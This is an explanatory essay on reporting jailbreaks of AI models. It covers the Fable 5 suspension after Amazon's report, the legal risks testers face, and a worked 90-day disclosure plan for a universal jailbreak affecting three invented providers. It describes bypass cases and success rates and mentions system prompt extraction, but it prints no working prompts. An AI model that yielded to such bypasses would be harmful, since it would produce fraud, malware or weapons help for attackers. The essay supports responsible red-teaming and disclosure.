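On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its later tests on weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and Moonshot, supported this. Anthropic also warned that no company could release a new model if the government recalled models over every narrow jailbreak.

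Moussouris went further and denied that Amazon had bypassed anything. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that the model had simply helped. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though by her account none of the other signers had read Amazon's report.

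Moussouris's judgment deserves considerable weight because she had read the evidence and said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). But by the usual definition, she was wrong about the word "jailbreak". Fable 5 refused a request, then did much the same work when the researchers phrased it differently. Wei and colleagues would have called that a jailbreak, and Anthropic called it a bypass, though one that reached only its safety margin. She had a stronger case that it gave attackers very little. Whether something is a jailbreak is easy to confuse with how much it helps attackers, and a government that hears "jailbreak" from the head of a large company may assume the worst about the harm.

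### Whether Anthropic had dismissed the report

Officials said that Anthropic's attitude had forced them to act. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no shutdown if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives another account, that Anthropic at first insisted the issue wasn't real and said it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

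Both sides spoke anonymously, and each had reasons to blame the other. But Anthropic's public statements show that it thought the finding was trivial, and it was probably right. It may also have said so in a way that made officials feel ignored. The administration regarded Moussouris as a partisan opponent, so her support didn't help.

The most important missing fact is when Amazon first told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon did so "promptly" but give no date, and Kahn wrote that the timing was unclear. Amazon was testing a model that had come out on 9 June, and Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June. Unless Amazon had found the problem before the launch, Anthropic had about two days at most to respond before the government knew, which is too short a time for CERT/CC to call a company unresponsive.

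Anthropic's alleged refusal might have justified a faster escalation, since under CERT/CC's guidance a finder has little further obligation to a company that has examined a report and declined to act. But it isn't known whether Anthropic gave that answer to Amazon before Jassy's call or only to officials afterwards. If it came afterwards, Amazon told Anthropic and the government at nearly the same time, rather than escalating a report that had been ignored.

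Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with governments. It is also not known what the other companies told officials, or whether any of them had told Anthropic first.

### What the escalation achieved

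Anthropic blocked the reported technique less than three weeks after Jassy's call. It probably would not have done so without the government, because it considered the behavior harmless. It also opened its public program for cyber jailbreaks, began working with other companies on a common severity scale, and promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards. Finders had wanted some of these changes for years. By comparison, Kuszmar waited more than two months for a general statement from OpenAI.

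Hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software also lost access, while attackers could still use other models that did the same things. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because the legal powers behind it were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems.

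The fix also has a drawback, because the new classifier causes false alarms. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's test results are evidence against the first claim, but the false alarms lend some support to the second. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the organizations most in need of help would now often get a weaker model's answers, and that most of them would never qualify for access to Mythos.

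The response looks even less proportionate when compared with the handling of GPT-5.6 Sol. The British institute found universal jailbreaks in that model that could keep it working on an attack over a long task, whereas Amazon's jailbreak was narrow. Yet the White House approved the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned, and OpenAI published the institute's findings the next day without any shutdown.

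There may be good reasons for the difference. OpenAI had already limited its release at the government's request, and it may have blocked some of the jailbreaks before the launch. An official had told Axios in June that only models at the level of Mythos counted as a national security threat. But the government hasn't published a standard that finders could use to predict which jailbreaks it will act on, or how. The severity of a jailbreak seems to have mattered less than the company's relationship with officials and the rank of the person who called them.

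An outside researcher is much more likely to have Kuszmar's experience than Jassy's. The Fable 5 case gives the few who do get officials' attention a reason to send more than the jailbreak. Amazon's report would have been harder to misread if it had also shown what weaker models could do with the same code and stated what Amazon wanted the government to ask for. Once officials had the report, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations and had no control over the finding's consequences.

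## The legal risks of testing, reporting and publishing

Amazon had little to fear from Anthropic when it reported its finding. Most finders are in a weaker position. They have probably broken the provider's terms of service just by testing the model, and a signed report identifies them to the provider. Providers have closed researchers' accounts. But there is no publicly known case of a provider suing anyone, or a prosecutor charging anyone, over a good-faith jailbreak report.

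### Account bans

A provider's usage policy lists what users may not ask for, usually including much that is legal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) explains that breaking this policy also breaks the terms of service, which the provider can enforce by closing the account or going to court. Jailbreak research therefore breaches the contract almost by definition, whatever the researcher intends.

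The best-documented bans come from the image generator Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen reported that it could reproduce copyrighted images. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney then banned him twice and changed its terms to threaten "legal action or a permanent ban" against users who try to infringe copyright. Southen opened two more accounts to finish his work. Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

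*MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks, found that repeated failed attempts on Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, led to suspension. The study left Ernie out of its main experiment and ran only a small test on it. It reported no such trouble with chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

Longpre and colleagues describe wider effects, based on informal discussions among themselves and with other researchers. Researchers may delay or limit safety tests because they can't risk losing an account they need for other work. They may choose milder attacks because they don't know how companies or other researchers will react. They may also show their results only to close contacts because they have no clear guidance on what to publish. These effects are plausible, but the discussions don't show how often research goes undone.

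A provider can also ban a finder while ignoring the report. Its misuse detection may close the account automatically before anyone opens the email explaining that the account was used for testing. The finder then can't check whether the jailbreak still works without opening a new account, which may be legally riskier than the original test.

### Hacking law in the United States

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account has permission to use it, so the provider would have to argue that breaking its terms cancelled that permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. It left open whether they can exceed their access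 by breaking a limit written only in a contract.

A ban worsens the finder's legal position because it explicitly withdraws the provider's permission. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Breaching the terms of use would not have violated the CFAA by itself.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. A jailbreak that gets a model to attack computer networks fits this description fairly well, but one that produces racist abuse may not. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that existing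 protections may not cover tests for discrimination or toxic language. The Justice Department's policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers and their allies asked for an exemption covering tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful output.

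The Register recommended refusing the proposed exemption, and the Librarian did. The main reason helps researchers, because the Register found that section 1201 probably doesn't apply to the usual techniques.

| What the researcher does | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | The new login is valid, and most district courts have held that using a valid login isn't circumvention, even without permission |
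| Works around limits on the number of requests | The limits don't require a password or key, and spacing out requests is closer to obeying them than to bypassing them |
| Writes a jailbreak prompt | The safeguards process it like any other prompt, and users don't need a key to get past them |
| Retrains a model in a way that weakens its safeguards | Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control, and even harmless retraining can weaken it |

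The Register also thought that the providers' control over accounts, not copyright law, held researchers back. An exemption would not have reopened Southen's account. The exemption might even have done harm by implying that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and request limits but not entirely about jailbreaks. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that a model has been trained not to reveal would be circumvention. If the agency is right, Pliny took a greater risk under section 1201 by extracting what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt than by getting the model to discuss explosives. A finder can usually demonstrate a jailbreak without extracting the system prompt.

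The decision is useful to a finder threatened with a claim under section 1201, but it isn't an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. It doesn't excuse stealing a password or breaking encryption, and it doesn't affect liability under the CFAA.

Another round is under way for exemptions that will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register says she intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore continue. *Policy Pulse* counted four petitions to renew it. The Office has sorted the proposals for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027. The deadline for petitions passed in August,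 so anyone who wants an exemption outside those classes must wait for the next round.

### What safe harbors promise

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked providers for two promises, and more than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Under a legal safe harbor, a provider would not sue people whose good-faith research followed its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a provider can cut off a researcher's access without suing.

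If providers protected researchers' accounts, criminals might claim to be researchers. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggested that providers let universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to protect, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

In 2025 Longpre and Appel were still asking providers for a legal safe harbor, partly because terms that prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection could deter ordinary testing. Anthropic has since invited anyone to report cyber jailbreaks, so punishing people for finding them would be awkward. But inviting reports doesn't guarantee that testers will keep their accounts, and no leading provider is known to have promised this to everyone who tests for jailbreaks in good faith.

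HackerOne, the bug bounty company, launched a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. They also waive some of their terms of service and support the researcher if someone else sues, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

The protection explicitly covers "safety bypasses", which would include jailbreaks. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively after a disagreement and shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith.

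However, each company has to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research applies to new programs by default. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so someone testing a universal jailbreak on five providers' models would need a promise from each. The framework is also available only to HackerOne's customers, and OpenAI runs its security bounty through a competitor, Bugcrowd.

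Adopting the safe harbor doesn't change a program's scope, so a provider could display HackerOne's badge and still list jailbreaks as out of scope. The finder could argue that the safe harbor covers any good-faith test of a listed product, even if the program won't accept the report. HackerOne's guidance supports that reading, since the company wants protection to apply by default to all good-faith research that the finder discloses ethically. The provider could reply that it never authorized tests its rules exclude.

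The gap is wider in programs that protect only people who follow all their rules. A company may have excluded jailbreaks only to avoid paying for them, but the exclusion could also remove the finder's legal protection. Most companies that mention jailbreaks in their policies refuse reports of them, so this could affect many finders. A provider could fix the problem by stating that "out of scope" means only that it won't pay.

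*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which CISA and its allies issued in July 2026, has a similar weakness. It urges companies to set the widest possible scope, avoid blanket NDAs and acknowledge reports quickly, for example within two to three business days. Under its sample safe harbor, a company promises not to pursue legal action against researchers who make "a good-faith effort to comply with this policy". This protection is limited to what the policy covers, and the sample doesn't mention account bans.

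The guide was also plainly written for software. Its examples of conduct that a company might prohibit include repeatedly accessing a system. That rule makes sense for someone who has broken into a database, but someone testing a jailbreak has to try the same prompt many times to show how reliably it works. A provider that copied the list unchanged could therefore prohibit careful testing.

### Britain and the European Union

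The joint guidance is only advice. *Policy Pulse* points out that it does not change the CFAA or Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime.

The British government has promised a very narrow legal defense for security researchers. The plan, as *Policy Pulse* described it in July 2026, would protect about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals. It would cover only British nationals with a particular accreditation, and only when they scan systems exposed to the internet. They could not use automated tools, and they would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming it or assessing its severity. Someone looking for jailbreaks could hardly work under those rules, because they have to try a prompt to find out whether it works.

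The government intends to put this defense in a National Security Bill. Members of the House of Lords from several parties proposed amending a different bill to make ministers review, within a year, whether good-faith researchers need a defense. The committee examining that second bill had not reached the amendment by early September.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have a vulnerability disclosure policy, according to CISA's guide. This should give finders more places to send reports. But a company can exclude jailbreaks from its policy, and publishing a policy doesn't settle whether a finder has broken a member state's computer-crime law.

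### Publishing without an answer

A provider's silence doesn't give the finder permission to publish. Suppose the provider's policy promises not to sue finders who keep a flaw confidential until it agrees to disclosure, but it never replies. Most security researchers would consider it reasonable to publish after CERT/CC's usual 45 days, but a finder who does so has broken the policy and may have lost its protection. A record of unanswered emails would probably help to show good faith, but it wouldn't restore the promise not to sue.

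CISA's guide recommends that policies include time frames for fixes and publication. This would reduce this problem if the finder could publish once the time ran out. A provider's silence also makes it harder to stay within the rules while testing. HackerOne advises researchers to ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed, but that doesn't help if the provider doesn't answer.

Publication can also lead to legal claims unrelated to hacking. In July 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology and a contractor, Mario Del Gaudio, to take down research on an iPhone flaw that had been public for about five weeks. Magnet Forensics, for which Del Gaudio had worked, said the research drew on secret techniques he had seen under contract. Paradigm Shift said the work was independent. The judge found that Magnet Forensics was likely to win on its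 trade-secret and contract claims. *Policy Pulse* notes that existing safe harbors deal with hacking laws and don't cover such claims.

An outsider who has only typed prompts into a chatbot has seen no confidential material, and so faces much less legal risk than former employees and contractors, or anyone who has signed a bounty NDA.

Even explicit threats over jailbreak research are hard to find. The Copyright Office noted in 2024 that researchers had given it no concrete example of a threatened lawsuit under section 1201. Midjourney's warning of legal action applied to all its users and didn't mention that law. OpenAI came closer to accusing a particular researcher when, after The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, it argued in court that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But the Times was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, so the dispute didn't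 involve a good-faith report of a jailbreak.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, wrote that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. The threat of a ban fits the known cases better than a fear of lawsuits does. Researchers still have reason to fear lawsuits, because companies threatened and sued academics who studied software security. A researcher without a lawyer might also take down a post after one stern letter, and the public would never hear of it.

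### Outputs that are illegal to possess

Some jailbreaks carry a legal risk that no provider can remove. If a model produces child sexual abuse material, possessing or sending the output may be a crime, even if it is synthetic and the finder only wanted to report it. In their paper on the FLARE-AI reporting system, Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, meaning that good intentions may be no defense. Image and video generators are especially likely to produce such cases.

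A screenshot is normally good evidence, but saving one of this material could be an offense, and emailing it could be another. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gave guidance on such material. Google sends researchers to its separate process for reporting illegal content.

A safe harbor doesn't help, because a company's promise not to sue doesn't stop the police from acting. The exemption researchers sought in 2024 wouldn't have helped either, since it dealt only with copyright law, although its supporters had cited synthetic child abuse material as an example of the output they wanted researchers to be free to test for.

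If a provider ignores the report, the finder shouldn't send stronger evidence to more people. Each copy could be a further offense and could put the recipient at risk too. The finder can name the model and describe the weakness in words, but should leave any attempt to reproduce it to people with legal authority.

Possessing instructions for weapons can also be a crime in some countries. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to possess, without a reasonable excuse, a document likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research can be a reasonable excuse, but a finder in Britain might have to prove that they kept a jailbroken model's bomb-making instructions for that purpose. Deleting the dangerous details once an expert has checked them would leave the finder with less to justify.

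## What a research group can do when its report is ignored

A research group has more control over a report before sending it than afterwards. It can choose what to test, what to sign and when to publish, and a silent provider can't undo those choices. A workable procedure therefore starts before the first test. Some of its steps follow published guidance, some copy what finders have done, and the rest are inferences from the cases already described. No official body has endorsed the inferred steps.

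### Decisions before testing

In the ethics guidelines for its 2026 security conference, USENIX tells researchers to consider ethics as early as possible and to ask how someone outside the project would judge the work. It also expects teams to let their most junior members make the decisions that are right for them. This matters in jailbreak research because junior members often read the harmful answers and risk their own accounts. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is useful at this stage because it covers harms from doing the research as well as from publishing it.

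Before it knows whether the provider will respond, the group should name one person to decide what to publish and someone outside the group who can veto the release of anything dangerous. This recommendation is an inference. If the group waits until the provider has gone silent, the people deciding will be annoyed and will have a paper to finish, which could bias their decision.

They should also write down what they will not publish. A sensible list includes the harmful answers permanently, and the prompts for as long as they work on any model that a provider can still fix. USENIX accepts that the most ethical course is sometimes not to publish at all. Barton-Cooper, for example, kept the full prompt private, and Rivasseau considers the code for the cipher attack safe to publish only once it no longer works.

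There is no published guidance on which agreements to refuse. Judging by the terms of the existing bounties, a group should refuse any NDA that has no end date or that forbids warning other affected providers, a coordinator or a government. This rules out the biological bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic as they now stand. If some members join such a bounty, they should probably stay out of the group's independent work, since it may be hard to prove later which project an idea came from. USENIX requires authors submitting to its 2027 conference to explain any material they can't provide because of an NDA.

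Testing will probably break the provider's terms of service, so the group should weigh the legal risks before it starts. USENIX expects researchers to have weighed those risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate in their circumstances.

Finally, the group should put its disclosure policy on its website before it has anything to disclose. Companies such as Google and Facebook, and some universities, have adopted policies for reporting flaws to others. According to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, such policies protect finders and make their intentions clear to the recipient. One page is enough for a small group, and CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* points to sample policies and templates.

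### What conferences expect

Academic groups also have to satisfy the conferences where they hope to publish. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) examined the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences since 2018 and found that most set no specific disclosure requirement. Yet 16 of the 23 security papers it sampled reported notifying someone. The sample is small, but it suggests researchers treat disclosure as an obligation even where written rules are vague.

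Under its 2026 guidelines, USENIX expects researchers to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait. Authors must say whom they told and what happened as a result, and reviewers may reject a paper if its authors told nobody. For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional but still recommends the same guidelines.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors submitting for 2027 to disclose by the deadline for answering reviewers, and allows more time only in exceptional cases. Its rule covers any kind of vulnerability in a deployed system, which is broad enough to include a jailbreak. NDSS, another leading security conference, asks authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to describe their disclosure, or at least their plan for it.

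These rules require the finder to notify the provider, but not to get a reply before publishing. They also allow dangerous material to be withheld. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 accepts partial or redacted material if the authors justify it. A group that needs more time after its paper is accepted can ask USENIX to hold the paper until the conference opens, on 11 August 2027.

### The first report

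In *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), the independent researcher Dominik Schwarz catalogued 41 ways in which language models can go wrong by acting on text without first checking it. Most of the experiments used 50 or 100 trials per model, each in a fresh session. Schwarz reported the failures carefully, sending the affected providers structured records of the prompts and answers, an identifier for each experiment and an explanation of how the failure worked.

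A jailbreak report could follow that pattern and add a few things that the cases above suggest a provider will ask about. It should contain:

- the model version, the access route, the settings and the dates;
- the full prompt and the range of forbidden topics it unlocks;
- the number of attempts and successes, with every attempt in a fresh conversation;
- a few redacted answers, with an expert's opinion of them if the group can get one;
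- what weaker public models do with the same requests;
- how many other providers are receiving the report;
- the planned publication date and what the group will publish then;
- a question someone can answer in one line, such as which team now has the report.

If the group is using an official security or safety address, it should send the prompt with the first report rather than waiting for a person to reply. Some providers appear to fix jailbreaks without replying, and a provider can only fix what it has received. The group should leave the prompt out of messages to general feedback forms or individual employees.

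The report shouldn't mention money. CERT/CC has seen inexperienced companies react badly when a finder's first message asks about a bounty, because they take the question for extortion.

The group should test the prompt on each provider's model, because a jailbreak that works on one may not work on another. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 attacks from online communities on nine commercial models and found limited transfer between them. The group should then notify every affected provider on the same day, in separate messages. Leaving a provider out until publication is a bad idea, even if that provider is likely to publish early. CERT/CC calls this nearly always the worst available choice.

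A research group can manage disclosure to three providers. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos call a disclosure large-scale when it involves five or more, and warn that it can become very complicated and stressful. They describe a Wi-Fi encryption flaw, reported in 2017, whose finders started with at least six companies; the number grew to 84 with a coordinator's help. A group facing a large-scale disclosure should go to a coordinator on the first day, as USENIX also suggests for widespread flaws.

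Ninety days is a reasonable upper limit for the embargo on a small group's first report. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days and recommends shorter embargoes when many companies are involved, because each additional company raises the chance of a leak. But retraining a model or a filter can take several attempts, and the public can't install a patch in the meantime.

### An invented case, from day 0 to day 90

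Suppose a group of four finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from three providers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to write fraud scripts, harassment campaigns and simple malware. In the group's tests, the prompt works in 41 of 50 attempts on Alder's model, 44 on Birch's and 46 on Cedar's. With only 50 attempts per model, Alder's true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%.

| Day | What the group does | Who receives it | Basis |
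|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the full report, with publication set for day 90 | All three providers, separately, at their official addresses | Guidance on prompt notice; the 90 days are an inference |
| 7 | Asks whether anyone has the report (Alder confirmed on day 2) | Birch and Cedar | Guidance |
| 10 | Replies to Birch, which has called jailbreaks out of scope for its bounty, that it wants no payment, and asks for the model safety team | Birch | Inference |
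| 14 | Sends a short message, without the prompt, that gives the date and subject of the first email | Cedar's feedback form and two Cedar researchers | Practice |
| 21 | Acknowledges Birch's decision to take no action and confirms the date | Birch | Inference |
| 30 | Retests after Alder announces a fix, and sends the results | Alder | Practice for retesting; inference for sending the results |
| 45 | Refers the case, with a list of every message so far | CERT/CC | Guidance |
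| 55 | Retests Alder's second fix and sends the results | Alder | As on day 30 |
| 76 | Sends the draft article and invites a statement | All three providers and CERT/CC | Guidance on sending a draft; the two weeks are an inference |
| 83 | Sends the draft again | Cedar's press office | Inference |
| 88 | Retests all three models | Nobody | Inference |
| 90 | Publishes a general description | The public | Guidance |

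Alder's first fix only partly works. On day 30, the original prompt fails in all 50 attempts, but new wordings of the same trick work in 9 of 50. Without the retest, Alder might not have known that its fix blocked only the original wording. By day 55, 100 fresh variants all fail, which puts the true success rate for such variants below about 3% at 95% confidence.

Once Birch has reviewed the report and declined to act, the group owes it very little under CERT/CC's guidance and could publish on day 21. But the same jailbreak still works on Alder's model, and Alder is trying to fix it. Publishing early to punish Birch would mostly hurt Alder, so the group keeps to day 90.

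Cedar doesn't quite fit CERT/CC's definition of a non-responsive company, which assumes that the company once replied. CERT/CC's separate advice for finders who can't reach a company at all amounts to the same choice between publishing and finding a coordinator. CERT/CC adds that hard-to-reach companies often become easier to reach "after a vulnerability or two is made public". The group has used Cedar's official address twice and then, like Rivasseau, written to individual researchers. Referring the case on day 45 gives CERT/CC its usual 45 days before the publication date. CERT/CC may turn the case down, but the group can still keep to its own publication date.

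The date can move earlier or later. If Alder asked on day 80 for another three weeks, the group should probably agree, because CERT/CC favors an extension for a company that has cooperated and has a reasonable explanation. Cedar could hardly expect an extension if it first wrote on day 89 with no plan. CERT/CC says finders never have to wait indefinitely for a company that isn't making progress.

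CERT/CC also considers an embargo over once the flaw becomes public or attackers start using it. The group should therefore search the main jailbreaking forums every week. Gasmi and colleagues point out that jailbreaks often circulate on Reddit, Discord and similar sites weeks or months before researchers study them formally. If this one turned up there on day 40, the group would tell all three providers at once and publish its general description, but still keep its own prompts private. If someone else reported the same jailbreak privately, that would be a reason to shorten the embargo.

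### Publishing in tiers

Schwarz divided the material from *Unvalidated Trust* into two sets. The public set contains the test protocol, sanitized prompts, scoring rules and summary results, with notes on what is missing. The restricted set contains the complete transcripts. Affected providers can use it to fix and retest their models, and peer reviewers can see it in confidence. Recipients may not share it.

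Under this arrangement, readers can't see the evidence, and the author could alter it later. To address this, Schwarz offers reviewers and providers a cryptographic commitment. The author runs the restricted archive through a function that produces a short fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered a single character of the archive. Anyone who has the fingerprint and later receives the archive can repeat the calculation to confirm that it is the same file. The group in the invented case could also post its fingerprint publicly on day 0, which would prove that it had the file by then. A fingerprint can show that nobody has changed the transcripts since the fingerprint was made, but it can't show that they are genuine.

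Schwarz's redaction method is harder to copy. Where a model produced dangerous code, Schwarz replaced file paths, system calls and similar details with neutral placeholders but kept the steps in order. That works reasonably well for malware, which needs those details to run. But the order of the steps may be what makes a jailbreak prompt work, so the group should describe only the broad class, such as a fictional scenario. Even that may reveal something, and Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) warn in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that releasing partial information can help adversaries.

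On day 90, the group publishes the names of the models, the broad class of jailbreak, the success rates before and after Alder's fixes, and a dated account of what each provider did. The prompts and transcripts stay in the restricted set because the prompts still work on Birch's and Cedar's models. The three providers, CERT/CC and the group's peer reviewers can have them on request. The group deletes the harmful answers after checking them and keeps only redacted samples.

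### If the answers concern biological weapons

If the same prompt also produced detailed help with a pathogen, the advice would change. Most of those changes are inferences, because the published guidance was written mainly for software.

The group would stop collecting answers once it had enough to show the problem, and would ask a biosecurity expert to review them. In later retests it could cap the model's reply at a sentence or two, which is usually enough to tell a refusal from the start of an answer and avoids producing further dangerous text.

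Waiting until day 45 to involve anyone besides the providers makes sense when a jailbreak produces fraud scripts, but it makes very little sense when the jailbreak helps with a pathogen. In the pathogen case, the group would write to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, on day 0, as well as to the providers. Those messages would name the models and describe the evidence but leave out the prompt. If Cedar hadn't answered by day 3, the group would try a second channel, and by day 7 it would ask the institutes and CERT/CC to help reach someone senior at Cedar. It would keep the prompt out of the shared report to CERT/CC.

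A provider might agree to look at the report only if the group joins its closed bounty and signs the NDA. The group should decline and point out that the provider already has everything it needs.

On day 90, the group would review its decision instead of publishing. The number of months the jailbreak has been open matters little when an attacker may need only one afternoon with it. The person in charge would meet the outside expert and ask whether the jailbreak still worked, who knew about it and whether anyone was doing anything about it. If all three providers had fixed it, the group could say that it had found a serious jailbreak and give the date of each fix. If Cedar had not fixed it, the group would withhold even the broad class of the technique.

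Whether to name Cedar in that situation is a hard choice. Barton-Cooper named the vulnerable models, but a more cautious group might first give the government institutes a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to get an answer from Cedar. It would name the company only if they failed, and would still not describe the method. The group would then repeat the review every few months so that a temporary silence did not become permanent through neglect.

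### If one model has open weights

Suppose instead that anyone can download Cedar's model, and the jailbreak still produces only fraud scripts and malware. Cedar can't recall downloaded copies, but it can warn its users and improve its next version. The group would still report the jailbreak to Cedar and later test the new version.

The many companies that run downloadable models for their own customers can do more, because each can add a filter in front of its copy. The group could send the report to the largest of them soon after day 0. It won't be able to find all the smaller ones, and Cedar probably won't either.

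The closest match in the published guidance is CERT/CC's advice for software whose maker doesn't know who has built it into other products. CERT/CC says that publication helps identify those companies, and it considers a large number of affected users behind unknown companies a reason for a shorter embargo. Following that advice, the group could publish a brief warning on day 45 that the refusals of Cedar's model are not enough and that anyone offering the model to the public should add separate checks.

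The group should not release the method on day 45, because the prompt also works on Alder's and Birch's models. It should choose when to warn people based on the least secure model, and decide when, if ever, to publish the prompt based on the hosted models.

### Writing up what each provider did

The fairest account of a provider's conduct is mostly a list. It gives the date of each message, the channel, whether the message contained the prompt, and the exact words of any reply. For Cedar it might run as follows:

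The group emailed Cedar's security address on days 0 and 7. On day 14 it used Cedar's feedback form and wrote to two Cedar researchers. It sent drafts of this article on days 76 and 83. By day 90 it had received no reply. The jailbreak worked in 45 of 50 attempts on day 88.

A real article would use calendar dates. It would not say that Cedar ignored the group or doesn't care about safety, because the group doesn't know that either is true. Cedar's staff may never have seen the emails. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, described his projects as facing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. An AI company's safety mailbox may well be similarly overloaded.

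CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* gives the example of Ammar Askar, who published a flaw in the game Minecraft in 2015 after its maker, Mojang, had twice ignored his requests for an update. He had wrongly concluded from the silence that Mojang had not tried to fix the flaw. Mojang had tried, but had not tested its fix against his demonstration, which still crashed the server. Askar wrote afterwards that he probably should have given Mojang a final warning. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* suggests sending a draft of the article with such a warning.

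The group needs to report Birch's replies with equal care. On day 10 Birch said that jailbreaks were out of scope for its bounty. It would have been unfair to report this as a refusal to fix the problem, because a bounty's scope determines what the company pays for. On day 21 Birch said that it planned no action, and the group can quote that. If Birch gave a reason, the article should include it, even if the group thinks it is a bad one.

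A provider needs more than one night's notice to comment before publication. CERT/CC suggests a few days, but a large company may need longer for its lawyers to approve a statement, so two weeks is kinder and little trouble for the group. CERT/CC prints companies' statements word for word in its own notices and accepts them even after publication. A group can do the same, with a length limit if it likes. It should correct factual errors that a provider points out, but it needn't let the provider edit its conclusions.

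The article should also cover the group's own conduct, including whether an email bounced, whether the group changed its date, and whether it sells AI security testing. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors to disclose financial interests related to their research, which is a good rule for a blog post too.

A careful record may eventually be useful to regulators as well as readers. According to CERT/CC's *Unresponsive Vendor*, the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the computer maker ASUS cited the company's failure to maintain an adequate process for handling researchers' vulnerability reports. The Commission made similar complaints against HTC America and Fandango. Those cases concerned ordinary security flaws, and it is unclear whether a regulator would treat unanswered jailbreak reports the same way. If one did, a dated list of those reports would be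 much better evidence than a post expressing anger at the provider.

### Can a small group afford this?

A 90-day procedure can be manageable even for a small group, and many groups that find jailbreaks are just two students with little money. The invented case takes 18 messages and about 500 test attempts, most of which a script can run. The work is substantial, but it is spread over three months. Schwarz managed coordinated disclosure and two sets of material alone.

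A group with less time could send each provider one report with a date in it and one reminder, refer the case to CERT/CC, and publish a short public notice. Without time for retests, the group shouldn't say whether a provider's fix worked, because it would have no basis for judging. CERT/CC says that finders don't have to see a case through, and that many companies are happy to receive a report from someone who then drops out. It isn't aware of any rule that obliges finders to report at all.

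The objection is stronger for dangerous jailbreaks, because a small group probably has no biologist to judge the answers and no lawyer to ask about keeping them. Such a group would do better to stop early and pass the case to a government institute than to attempt the full procedure badly.

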